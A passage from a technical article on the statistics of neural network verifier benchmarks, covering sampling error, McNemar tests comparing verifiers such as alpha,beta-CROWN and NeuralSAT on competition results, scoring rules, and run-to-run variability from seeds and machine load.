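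The square root of this is the finite-population correction, which multiplies the standard error. For 100 images out of 10,000 it is 0.995. At a certified fraction of 60%, it lowers the standard error from 4.90 to 4.87 points, a negligible change. For a sample of half the test set, the reduction would be 29%. Filtered benchmarks fall in between. About 1,134 test images pass the filter for the medium CIFAR-100 network, and a sample of 100 of them has a standard error 4.5% below the binomial value.

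When n equals N, the correction is zero. The two CIFAR-10 networks that α,β-CROWN attempted on all 10,000 test images therefore have certified accuracies with no sampling error for claims about that test set. For a claim about new photographs of the same kind, the test set is itself a sample, so the correction does not apply and the margin is still about 0.9 points.

### The benchmark as a complete list

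Competition organisers could fairly say that their results have no sampling error, because the tools run on every instance in a fixed list. On this view, an interval for sampling error is irrelevant, and putting one around the number of solved instances wrongly suggests that the count is uncertain.

The objection is strongest for the ACAS Xu benchmark, which consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to a single network each, which makes 186 instances. The networks are not a random sample from a larger collection. An engineer who wants to know whether they satisfy the ten properties needs the answers for these 186 instances and has no use for a prediction about others.

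But most people who read a benchmark table want to choose a verifier for their own networks, or to know how robust a network is on images it will meet later. The competition's rules reflect this interest. In 2025, participants had to fix their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets, a precaution that would be pointless if only performance on a known list mattered. Several benchmarks also come with a script that generates new instances from a random seed. One, on the remaining life of aircraft components, picks input points at random from a test data set for its robustness and monotonicity properties. When a script generates the instances, the population is precisely everything the script could have produced.

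The same dispute arises over tests of language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, illustrates the difference with results from 22 language models. The usual standard error, which treats the questions as a random sample, gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

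Both sides are right, but about different claims. "α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2026" needs no sampling interval, and neither does the statement that it solved more of them than another tool did. "α,β-CROWN solves about 80% of such instances" does need one, as does "this network is robust on 60% of photographs". A filtered list can support the 80% claim if "such instances" means instances that pass the same filter, but the claim about photographs requires the conversion described above. If somebody picked the instances by hand, no formula can identify a population that they represent, so a paper can report only the count.

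Prediction also becomes less reliable when developers have seen the list before. Of the 24 benchmarks in the main track of 2026, 15 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, so developers have had time to adapt their tools to them. Yadav and Bottou measured a similar effect for classifiers by reconstructing 50,000 MNIST test digits that the creators had never distributed. A classic network had an error rate of 0.82% on the familiar 10,000 digits and 1.08% on the other 50,000. The classifiers' ranking stayed broadly the same, so reuse seems to have distorted the error rates more than the comparisons. It is unknown whether the same holds for verifiers.

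### Measures that state their target and sample size

Some researchers have proposed measures of robustness that build the sampling question into the definition. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, start from the critical epsilon of an image, which is the largest radius at which the network is still robust around it. They then choose a tolerated failure rate σ, for example 5%, and define the robustness margin ε_σ by

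Pr[critical epsilon < ε_σ] = σ

Whereas a certified fraction is the share of images certified at a fixed radius, the robustness margin is the radius at which the network is robust on a fixed share of correctly classified images, such as 95% when σ = 5%.

A confidence interval for this radius needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Among the critical epsilons of n images, the number below the true margin follows a binomial distribution with success probability σ. The quantiles of this binomial distribution determine which two of the sorted critical epsilons serve as limits. For 100 images and σ = 5%, the limits are the second and eleventh smallest values, which enclose the true margin with a probability of 95.1%. Kielhöfer and colleagues also offer a shortcut that assumes the critical epsilons are log-normally distributed.

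The assumption-free and log-normal methods were tested on three MNIST networks, using 1,000 random samples of each size drawn from critical epsilons computed in advance. To identify the more robust of two networks reliably, the assumption-free method needed at least 200 images and the log-normal method about 100. These numbers depend on how much the three networks differed in robustness, so they are not a general rule. With fewer than 20 images, the assumption-free method often ranked one of two equally robust networks above the other. This happens because, even in a sample of 20, the binomial probability that no image falls below the 5% quantile is 0.95^20, or 36%, and then even the smallest value is too high to serve as a lower limit. Keeping that probability below 2.5% requires at least 72 images.

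Kielhöfer and colleagues leave the population open because it depends on the task. Their own test images were the first hundred of each digit in the MNIST file. The first half of the file has about 500 of each digit, so high-school students wrote all the images they used. The paper also recommends adding images until the intervals of two networks no longer overlap. Each check is another opportunity to stop at a chance difference, so the 95% level no longer holds exactly.

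Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, aim at a guarantee for inputs outside the sample. Their method draws a large random sample and records two numbers for each input: the network's confidence in its prediction and the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Choose a confidence level κ and a radius ρ (here a distance, not a correlation). If no sampled input has confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

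Pr[distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ] < ε/p_min

ε is an error rate the user chooses, and p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs with such high confidence. The method cannot certify confidence levels that are too rare in the sample. The required sample size does not depend on network size or the number of pixels.

The guarantee requires many inputs because it holds for all values of κ and ρ at once. With ε = 0.25%, p_min = 5% and δ = 1%, the bound is 5% and the method needs 31,635 inputs. A stricter setting, with a bound of 1%, needs 989,534. For a single pair of κ and ρ chosen in advance, the reasoning used earlier for a hundred proofs out of a hundred would need about 2,100 inputs to bound the joint probability of high confidence and low robustness by 0.25%.

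No ordinary image collection is that large. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so Blohm and colleagues generated their samples by adding random noise to validation images. Many noisy copies of one digit are not independent draws from the population of digits, so the problem of clusters returns. Their theory allows for a mismatch between the sampled and the true distribution. If the probability of every event differs by at most Λ between the two, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the first setting and Λ = 1%, the bound rises from 5% to 31%. With the stricter setting, Λ = 0.5% is enough to raise it above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

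In practice the method did better than this worst case. Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks and compared each guarantee with 10,000 test images. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials and inconsistent in 19. With δ = 1%, one would expect only two or three failures, although the check is noisy and the trials are not independent, because many share a network. Five of the six failures for one type of MNIST network came from a single split of the data, which suggests that the sampling caused them. Many of the trials also measured distance with a PGD attack, which can miss the nearest counterexample. In those trials the guarantee covers only counterexamples that the attack can find.

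## Comparing two verifiers on the same instances

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances (Wilson interval 57.7–70.8%). NeuralSAT, which combines bounding with techniques from solvers for logical formulas and came second overall, solved 112 (49.1–62.7%). Because both tools ran on the same 200 instances, the five-point overlap between the intervals does not show that the gap of 17 instances could easily be chance. The gap may be overwhelming evidence of a real difference or hardly any, depending on which instances each tool solved.

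### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Requiring two tools' 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the tools run on separate samples. If each solved fraction has the same standard error s, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference between two independent fractions is √2 · s, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 · s, or 2.77s, is significant at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals to separate is equivalent to testing at a significance level of about 0.6%.

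Sharing the instances creates a bigger problem. The variance of a difference is

Var(p̂_A − p̂_B) = Var(p̂_A) + Var(p̂_B) − 2 · Cov(p̂_A, p̂_B)

The covariance between the two tools' results can't be calculated from their separate intervals. If a sample happens to include many hard images, both tools usually do worse, and this shared effect cancels out of the difference. The covariance is then positive, and the difference is more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Tools that succeed on different kinds of instance can have a covariance that is near zero or negative.

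### The two-by-two table

To compare tools A and B, sort the instances into four groups.

| | B solved it | B did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved it** | a | b |
| **A did not solve it** | c | d |

Verifier A solves a + b instances and verifier B solves a + c, where a is the number of instances both solve, b the number only A solves, and c the number only B solves. The gap between them is b − c, which doesn't depend on a or on d, the number neither solves. Only the b + c discordant instances provide evidence about which tool is better. Adding a thousand easy instances that both tools solve would shrink the gap in percentage points but would not change that evidence.

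Here are two invented pairs of tools with the same totals on 100 instances.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 62 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 62 |
| Second pair | 40 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 70 | 62 |

In both pairs, A's Wilson interval is 60.4–78.1% and B's is 52.2–70.9%. In the first pair, A solved every instance that B solved and eight more. If either tool were equally likely to win each disagreement, all eight would rarely go to the same tool. In the second pair, the tools disagreed on 52 instances, of which A solved 30 and B solved 22. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

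### McNemar's exact test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar turned this reasoning into a test in 1947. Suppose the tools are equally likely to solve a random instance from the population. Then "only A" and "only B" are equally likely outcomes, and each discordant instance goes either way with probability one half. Let m = b + c be the number of discordant instances and k the smaller of b and c. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

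p = 2 · [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m

with a maximum of 1. For the first pair, m = 8 and k = 0, so p = 2/256, or 0.008. For the second, m = 52 and k = 22, which gives p = 0.33.

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two tools are equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. Like a confidence interval, it concerns the population of instances, not the particular list tested. Some discordant instances may also favor the other tool when the same tools run again.

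With many discordant instances, a simpler version of the test compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution. For small counts, this approximation is unreliable and can reject too often, while the exact test rejects too rarely. With ten discordant instances, for example, a split of nine to one is significant (p = 0.021) but eight to two is not (p = 0.109). If the tools were equally good, the exact test would therefore declare a difference in only 2.1% of such cases, instead of the permitted 5%.

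The mid-p test is a compromise. It subtracts the probability of the observed smaller count from the exact p-value:

mid-p = p − C(m, k) / 2^m, for b ≠ c

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, used complete enumeration to compare the error rates and power of several versions of the McNemar test. They found that the mid-p version performs well, and describe mid-p tests as a balance between overly conservative exact methods and large-sample methods that often exceed their stated error rate. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

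*Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, uses the mid-p test when there are fewer than 20 discordant examples and the chi-squared version otherwise. The mid-p formula in its appendix subtracts only half of the last term, while the usual definition subtracts all of it. For a split of five to none, the appendix formula gives a p-value of 0.047 and the usual definition gives 0.031.

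All versions assume that the discordant instances are independent, which is doubtful when a benchmark reuses images or specifications. If six discordant instances come from only two images, they may amount to only two independent observations, and two observations that favor the same tool give p = 0.5. A cautious analyst would determine which tool solved more instances for each image, then apply the test to the images.

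### The six-instance floor

The most favourable split for a given gap is one in which the weaker tool solved nothing that the stronger one missed. Then k = 0 and the formula reduces to

p = 2 / 2^m

A two-sided exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant instances, and if there are exactly six, all must favor the same verifier. A split of five to none gives p = 0.0625, and six to none gives 0.031. A gap of less than six percentage points on 100 instances, or less than three points on 200, therefore cannot be significant at this level. Published comparisons often rest on smaller gaps.

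The mid-p test lowers the minimum number of discordant instances needed for significance at the 5% level to five, because a five-to-none split gives p = 0.031 and a four-to-none split gives p = 0.0625. However, it has a weaker guarantee against false positives. If the tools are equally good and disagree on exactly five instances, the test will wrongly declare a difference 6.25% of the time, whenever all five go the same way. An author who sees such a split before choosing the test can therefore choose whether the difference is significant.

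The required gap grows when each tool solves some instances that the other misses. The next table gives the smallest gap that reaches an exact p-value below 0.05.

| Solved only by the weaker tool | Solved only by the stronger tool | Gap, 100 instances | Gap, 200 instances | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 points | 3 points | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 points | 3.5 points | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 points | 4 points | 0.039 |
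| 5 | 15 | 10 points | 5 points | 0.041 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 points | 6.5 points | 0.035 |
| 25 | 42 | 17 points | 8.5 points | 0.0498 |

### An interval for the difference

A p-value alone gives no idea of how large the difference is, so a comparison also needs an interval. Score each instance +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (b − c)/n, which is the difference between the solved fractions. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, so the variance of a single score is (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, and hence the interval

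(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is 2.7 percentage points for the first invented pair and 7.2 for the second. Treating the two tools' samples as independent would have given 6.7 points for both.

This interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single fraction. For a split of four to none on 150 instances, it runs from 0.1 to 5.2 points and excludes zero, although the exact p-value is 0.125. A simple correction is to add one to b, one to c and two to n before applying the formula, which changes the interval to −0.5 to 5.8 points. With 100 instances, the corrected interval just includes zero for a split of five to none and excludes it for six to none, in line with the exact test. All intervals for differences below use this correction.

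### When the totals reveal the split

Competition reports usually give totals but not discordant counts. The totals are enough, however, if one tool solved every instance, because the other tool cannot have solved any that the first missed, so c = 0.

Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances of the malware benchmark MalBeWare and NeuralSAT solved 146. The verifiers therefore differ on four instances, all in α,β-CROWN's favor. An exact two-sided McNemar test gives p = 0.125, so the gap of 2.7 percentage points is too small to be significant at the 5% level. The evidence could be even weaker, because the four instances may share a specification and so not be independent.

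On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances and NeuralSAT solved 1,070. The gap is only 0.9 percentage points, a third of the gap on MalBeWare, but all ten discordant instances favor α,β-CROWN, and p is about 0.002. The interval for the difference is 0.3 to 1.5 points. NeuralSAT missed eight proofs and two counterexamples, so comparing only certified fractions would leave eight discordant instances and give p = 0.008.

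On a small benchmark, the gap between two verifiers can be large without being statistically significant. The cersyve benchmark has 12 instances that concern the safety of control systems. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, solved eight. The gap is 33 percentage points, but the two verifiers differ on only four instances, all in α,β-CROWN's favor, so the p-value is 0.125, the same as on MalBeWare. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling, solved six, and its 50-point gap to α,β-CROWN is just large enough to be significant.

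### When the totals leave the split open

If neither tool solved every instance, the totals determine b − c but only set limits on b and c. The number of instances solved only by the weaker tool is at least zero and at most the smaller of two numbers, the weaker tool's total and the number of instances the stronger tool failed to solve. Because b − c is fixed, each additional instance solved only by the weaker tool requires another solved only by the stronger tool, which weakens the evidence of a difference. The lower and upper limits therefore give the smallest and largest possible p-values.

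On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN solved 175 of 200 instances and NeuralSAT solved 153. α,β-CROWN left 25 unsolved, so NeuralSAT solved at most 25 that α,β-CROWN did not. The counts of instances solved by only one tool therefore range from 22 for α,β-CROWN and 0 for NeuralSAT to 47 and 25. Across this range, p is at most 0.013, so the difference is significant however much the two sets of solved instances overlap.

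The same calculation is much less conclusive for CIFAR-100. α,β-CROWN left 71 instances unsolved, so the split could range from 17–0 to 88–71, and the p-value from about 0.00002 to 0.2.

On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 153 of 180 instances and NeuralSAT solved 152. However many instances both tools solved, the number solved only by α,β-CROWN is one more than the number solved only by NeuralSAT. When these two counts differ by one, exactly half of the binomial distribution lies at or below the smaller count, so the two-sided exact McNemar test gives p = 1. These results give no basis for saying which tool is better.

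| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Possible splits | Exact p | Widest 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 150 | 150 | 146 | 4–0 | 0.125 | −0.5 to 5.8 points |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,070 | 10–0 | 0.002 | 0.3 to 1.5 points |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 | 153 | 22–0 to 47–25 | 0.0000005 to 0.013 | 2.7 to 19.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 | 112 | 17–0 to 88–71 | 0.00002 to 0.2 | −3.8 to 20.7 points |
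| CORA | 180 | 153 | 152 | 1–0 to 28–27 | 1 | −7.6 to 8.7 points |

Each p-value applies to a single comparison chosen in advance. A reader who searches many pairs of tools for the most striking gap needs a stricter significance threshold.

For CIFAR-100, the run times that Kaulen and colleagues list for each instance show at least 40 instances that neither tool solved. NeuralSAT can therefore have solved at most 31 of the 71 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, which lowers the largest possible p-value from 0.2 to about 0.07. The p-value would exceed 0.05 only if NeuralSAT solved at least 26 of those 71.

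NeuralSAT probably did not prove dozens of instances that α,β-CROWN did not, because it usually took about two to five times as long on the instances that both tools proved. On instance 197, for example, α,β-CROWN needed 16.9 seconds and NeuralSAT 81.2, with a limit of 100 seconds. The difference on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably real, but this conclusion is based on speed, not a statistical test. Reporting the exact values of b and c would settle the matter and add only two numbers to a results table.

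For CORA, the run times list 23 instances that no tool solved. α,β-CROWN left 27 unsolved, so NeuralSAT can have solved at most four that α,β-CROWN missed. The most even split possible is therefore five instances solved only by α,β-CROWN and four solved only by NeuralSAT. The p-value is still 1, but the widest interval for the difference shrinks to between −3.0 and 4.1 points.

A verifier with a higher total may still fail on instances that a lower-scoring one solves. On MalBeWare, PyRAT solved 139 instances and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, solved 137. PyRAT found 18 counterexamples to nnenum's 12, so it must have falsified at least six instances that nnenum did not. nnenum proved 125 instances to PyRAT's 121, so it must have proved at least four that PyRAT did not. Only one of the two tools therefore solved each of at least ten instances, and the most uneven split that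 fits the totals is six to four, with p = 0.75. For someone who can run both tools, knowing that they solve different instances is more useful than knowing which total is higher.

### What counts as solved

The test assumes that each instance was scored correctly. The 2025 organisers scored the results twice, once counting a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when they reran it, and once allowing an error of one millionth. Wu (2025) explained in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have the same totals under both scorings on all five benchmarks in the table above.

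The strict and tolerant scorings differ on SoundnessBench, where all 50 instances in 2025 had a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50. The strict scoring credited NeuralSAT with 42 solved instances, but 12 of these were supposed proofs, which must be false if every instance has a counterexample. The tolerant scoring rejected those 12. Among instances that only one verifier solved, α,β-CROWN leads eight to none (p = 0.008) under the strict scoring and 20 to none (p = 0.000002) under the tolerant one.

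A change in scoring can also reverse a narrow lead. The MetaRoom benchmark has 100 instances that test image classifiers against small camera movements. Under the strict scoring, PyRAT solved 100 and α,β-CROWN solved 99. Under the tolerant scoring, the organisers rejected two of PyRAT's answers, and α,β-CROWN led by 99 to 98. The p-value is 1 for both leads, so neither was evidence of a difference between the verifiers.

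McNemar's test also counts a wrong answer the same as no answer, while the competition deducts 150 points for it. On CIFAR-100, the organisers rejected four of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. With those penalties, NeuralSAT scored 520 points to PyRAT's 860, although it solved 112 instances to PyRAT's 86. A test on solved instances could therefore favour NeuralSAT even though the competition ranked PyRAT higher. Since a verifier's purpose is to give guarantees, the number of rejected answers is worth reporting alongside the p-value.

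### Significance, importance and equality

A difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. On safeNLP, the evidence favours α,β-CROWN, but the upper end of the interval for its advantage is only about 1.5 points. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no parameter tuning, and for many users this could outweigh an extra answer on one instance in a hundred. A team that needs an answer for every sentence might care a great deal about the ten that NeuralSAT left unresolved. Whether the difference matters depends on how a missing answer affects the user, which the test does not measure.

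With enough instances, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose one tool solves every instance that another solves, plus a further 0.2% of the benchmark. On 200 instances, it would solve 0.4 more on average, and the test will almost certainly show no significant difference. On 10,000, it would solve 20 more on average, and a gap of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.000002, even though the difference is still 0.2 percentage points.

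The opposite mistake is to read a large p-value as proof that two tools are equally good. On cersyve, PyRAT's result is not significantly worse than α,β-CROWN's, but the interval for the difference runs from −2 to 59 points, so the tools could be nearly equal or very far apart. Twelve instances are too few to tell which, and too few to justify calling the two tools "comparable" in a paper.

To support a claim of equality, an author must decide how large a difference would matter and check that the whole interval lies within that margin. For CORA, even the widest interval that the run times allow, −3.0 to 4.1 points, lies within a margin of five points, but not within a margin of two. The p-value of 1 doesn't show whether the interval is narrow enough, since it would also be 1 if the split were 28 to 27 and the interval ran from −7.6 to 8.7 points.

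Verifiers with equal solved fractions can also differ in speed. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2025, so there are no discordant instances to compare. On a typical proof, nnenum took between one and two seconds, α,β-CROWN about eight and NeuralSAT about 18, including startup time. That difference might matter to an engineer who checks a network after every change, but the solved fraction does not reflect it because all three tools finished within the 116-second limit.

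## Random choices inside a verifier and the time limit

If the organisers repeated the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum would probably solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances again, because they finished well before the time limit. On CIFAR-100, where many searches run out of time, the number of solved instances could easily change.

A sound verifier that makes random choices can find a proof or a counterexample in one run and run out of time on the same problem in another, but it cannot report "verified" in one run and "falsified" in the next.

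### What can differ between two runs

Suppose a single random start of the falsification attack leads to a counterexample with probability q. An attack with K independent starts then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K

If each random start has a probability q of one in 1,000 of finding a counterexample, the attack succeeds 9.5% of the time with 100 starts, 63% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 5,000. Every run finds an easy counterexample and no run finds a very well hidden one, but between these extremes the result depends on the attack's random starting points. Branch and bound may still find a counterexample that the attack missed before the time limit.

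The search also involves arbitrary choices. At each step the verifier scores the possible splits and takes the best, and when two scores are equal, it has to break the tie somehow. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) describe a verifier called NeuralSAT in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It chooses a ReLU by score but decides at random whether to try it first as active or inactive. It also works out the logical consequences of each choice in an arbitrary order. NeuralSAT learns a new rule from every dead end, so a different order can lead to different rules and a longer or shorter search. Lu and Kumar (2019) noticed in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* that a few poor splits early or midway through a search could greatly increase the total number needed.

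Several verifiers also pass part of the work to a general optimisation solver. NeuralSAT, for example, uses the commercial solver Gurobi for linear constraints. According to Gurobi, its software breaks ties throughout with random numbers, including in its own branching, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. The company therefore says that runs with the same model, settings, version and computer follow the same path to the same result, even on several threads. Changing the seed or the order of the constraints changes the path. A script that stores constraints in a Python set can reorder them without its author noticing.

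In other parallel programs, if several threads take subproblems from a shared queue, the operating system influences which thread finishes first, and this can change the order of the search from one run to the next.

The load on the machine also affects solving time. Lu and Kumar verified properties in parallel on a machine with 20 processor cores, with one property per core and Gurobi limited to one thread. The average solving time was much shorter when about four cores were busy than when 16 were. They do not give the size of the effect or its cause, which may be that cores typically share memory and cache. Their comparison of methods is still fair because they ran every method with 16 cores busy, but they warn others to allow for the effect when using their times. Leading verifiers now do most of their bounding on GPUs, so this effect may be smaller for them.

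Machine load usually affects only how far a search gets before the time limit. It can also change the search path if the program uses elapsed time to decide what to do next. In one experiment, Duong and colleagues had NeuralSAT restart its search with a new order of splits after 300 branches or 50 seconds, whichever came first. On a busy machine, the 50 seconds may run out after fewer branches, which changes the rest of the search. Gurobi offers a limit on computational work as a deterministic alternative to its time limit.

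Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but the result is still one random draw from those that different seeds would have given. A harmless change to the code can have the same effect as changing the seed.

### From speed to verdicts

A simple model shows how variation in speed becomes variation in verdicts. Suppose the logarithm of the run time on instance i varies between runs according to a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ. The verifier solves the instance when the run time is below the limit, which has probability

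p_i = Φ((log limit − μ_i)/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Logarithms (natural ones here) are convenient because a slower machine or a larger search tree multiplies the run time. The median run time is e^μ_i, and an instance whose median equals the limit has p_i = 0.5.

An example from Gurobi gives a rough value for σ. With five different seeds, its solver took 8.79, 19.51, 19.87, 23.1 and 47.46 seconds on the same problem. The logarithms of these times have a standard deviation of 0.60, and the median time under the model is 20.6 seconds. The solver would then succeed in 11% of runs with a limit of 10 seconds, 73% with a limit of 30 seconds and 96% with a limit of 60 seconds.

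The table shows which instances are borderline at a time limit of 100 seconds, meaning that p_i is between 5% and 95%.

| σ | A run one standard deviation slow takes | Median run times of borderline instances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% longer | 92–109 seconds |
| 0.2 | 22% longer | 72–139 seconds |
| 0.6 | 82% longer | 37–268 seconds |

A σ of 0.05 might describe a verifier that follows the same path every time on a machine whose load varies slightly. If different seeds lead to very different search trees, σ could be much larger. For example, NeuralSAT took 81.2 seconds on one of the CIFAR-100 instances, where the limit was 100 seconds. If 81.2 seconds is its median time on that instance, it would almost always solve it within the limit with σ = 0.05, but only 85% of the time with σ = 0.2 and 64% with σ = 0.6.

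### How much the solved fraction varies

On a fixed list, the result on instance i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which is zero if the verifier always or never solves it. If the results on different instances vary independently between runs, the variances add up:

Run variance of the solved fraction = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/n²

Suppose a verifier always solves 115 of 200 instances, never solves 75, and independently solves each of the other 10 half the time. The number solved then has a mean of 120 and a variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Its standard deviation is √2.5, or about 1.6 instances, which is 0.8 percentage points of the solved fraction.

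Two runs of this verifier disagree on instance i with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is one half for each of the ten borderline instances, so they disagree on five instances on average. Their totals differ by at least three instances, or 1.5 points, in 26% of pairs of runs. A developer who makes a change with no real effect and runs each version once therefore has a 13% chance of seeing an improvement of at least 1.5 points.

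McNemar's test protects well against false positives here because it treats each discordant instance as a fair coin toss, an assumption that two independent runs of the same tool satisfy exactly. In this example, the exact test would show a significant difference between the two runs less than 1% of the time.

Whether ten borderline instances is a realistic number depends on how many instances have run times near the limit. Suppose there are g instances per unit of log time in that region, spread evenly. Adding up p_i(1 − p_i) over them gives approximately

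Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ≈ gσ/√π

If 30 of the 200 instances have median times between half the limit and twice the limit, g is 30/log 4, or about 22. With σ = 0.2, the sum is 2.4, almost the same as in the example. Doubling σ would roughly double the variance.

Predicting performance on new instances requires a different calculation, because p_i now varies at random with the instance. Let p̄ be its mean over the population. The variance of a single result Y has two parts, one from the run and one from the choice of instance:

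Var(Y) = E[p_i(1 − p_i)] + Var(p_i)
= (p̄ − E[p_i²]) + (E[p_i²] − p̄²)
= p̄(1 − p̄)

With one independent run per randomly drawn instance, the solved fraction has the usual binomial variance. An ordinary confidence interval therefore already includes run-to-run variation, and adding a further allowance would count it twice. If the 200 instances in the example represent the population, the solved fraction on a new sample of 200 has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Eliminating run-to-run variation would reduce this only to 3.4 points. Repeating runs therefore adds little to a prediction for new instances, though it helps a good deal in assessing a small difference on a fixed list.

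### Conditions that all instances share

These formulas assume that random variation is independent across instances. If a machine is slow for a whole evening, it slows every instance that runs on it, and the errors no longer cancel out.

Let p(r) be the share of the population that the verifier solves under run conditions r, such as a particular seed or machine load. If all n randomly drawn instances run under the same conditions, then

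Var(solved fraction) = E[p(r)(1 − p(r))]/n + Var(p(r))

Independent run-to-run variation in the solved fraction shrinks as n grows, but variation shared across instances does not. A machine that takes 10% longer on everything has the same effect as a time limit about 9% shorter. With 22 instances per unit of log time, the verifier then solves about two fewer instances out of 200, a drop of one percentage point. If the machine's speed varies by about 10% from one run of the benchmark to the next, the solved fraction varies by about one point for this reason alone. On a list of 20,000 similar instances, the independent variation would fall from 0.8 to 0.08 points, while the shared variation would still be about one point.

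A shared slowdown can also make the result of McNemar's test misleading. Suppose two copies of the same verifier run on the 200 instances, and the second copy's machine takes a third longer. The second copy then solves about six fewer instances within the time limit. If nothing else varies, the instances that only one copy solves split six to none, and p = 0.031. The difference is real, but a reader would attribute it to the tools rather than the machines. Running both tools on the same machine, in alternating order and under the same load, removes most of this problem. Different kinds of hardware differ in rounding as well as speed.

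A shared seed can have a similar effect. If an attack resets its random number generator to the same seed for every image, it may start from the same relative position in each region. On a single network, a starting position that helps the attack succeed on one image could also help on others. The size of this effect is unclear, but giving each instance its own seed avoids it.

### Repeated runs of verifiers

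Published repeat runs of neural network verifiers seem to be rare. In *SoundnessBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark with planted counterexamples, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran α,β-CROWN with five seeds on two small networks from the benchmark. α,β-CROWN was the only verifier they tested that accepts a seed.

On one network, the share of instances with planted counterexamples that α,β-CROWN falsified ranged from 55.6% to 66.7%. These percentages match five and six instances out of nine, so one instance could account for the whole range. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation to the random starting points of the PGD attack. α,β-CROWN always timed out on the same network's instances without a planted counterexample.

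The verdicts on the other network were the same for all five seeds, but many were wrong because the version of α,β-CROWN used had a bug in how it handled one type of layer. With every seed, it "verified" all the instances with a planted counterexample under one splitting method and 75% of them under the other. Consistent results across seeds are therefore not evidence that a verifier is sound.

The experiment shows that random starts can change a verdict, but it covers only two of the benchmark's 26 networks. It also gives little information about the time limit, because the ordinary instances on the first network timed out in every run and no result on the second changed.

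Duong and colleagues repeated runs on a much larger scale, testing NeuralSAT and competing verifiers three times on each of 683 instances, most from the 2022 competition, with time limits of 15 or 30 minutes. They report only the median results, so readers cannot tell how many verdicts changed between runs.

Taking the median also does less to stabilise verdicts than one might expect. If an instance counts as solved when at least two of three runs finish in time, its probability of being solved is

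p²(3 − 2p)

For p = 0.8 this is 0.90, so the verdict is steadier than a single run's. For p = 0.5 it is still 0.5, so the verdict is no more certain than before. Averaging the three results would reduce the variance to a third of a single run's in both cases.

### Repeated runs of mixed-integer solvers

There is far more evidence on solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Verifying a ReLU network can be written as such a program, with a variable for each ReLU that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. One method that Lu and Kumar tested passes the whole problem to Gurobi in this form. Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, so their behaviour is a reasonable guide to what can happen in a verifier, although the amount of variation may differ.

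*Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013), a tutorial, traces much of the variation to ties that a solver has no good way to break. It describes an experiment in which SCIP solved 67 problems 100 times each, with the rows and columns in a different random order every time. The ratio of the slowest to the fastest time was at least 1.29 for every problem and reached 915 for one. A single-threaded program that makes no random choices can show the same behaviour. In an example from *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021), five orderings of the same constraints gave SCIP run times from 22 to 100 seconds.

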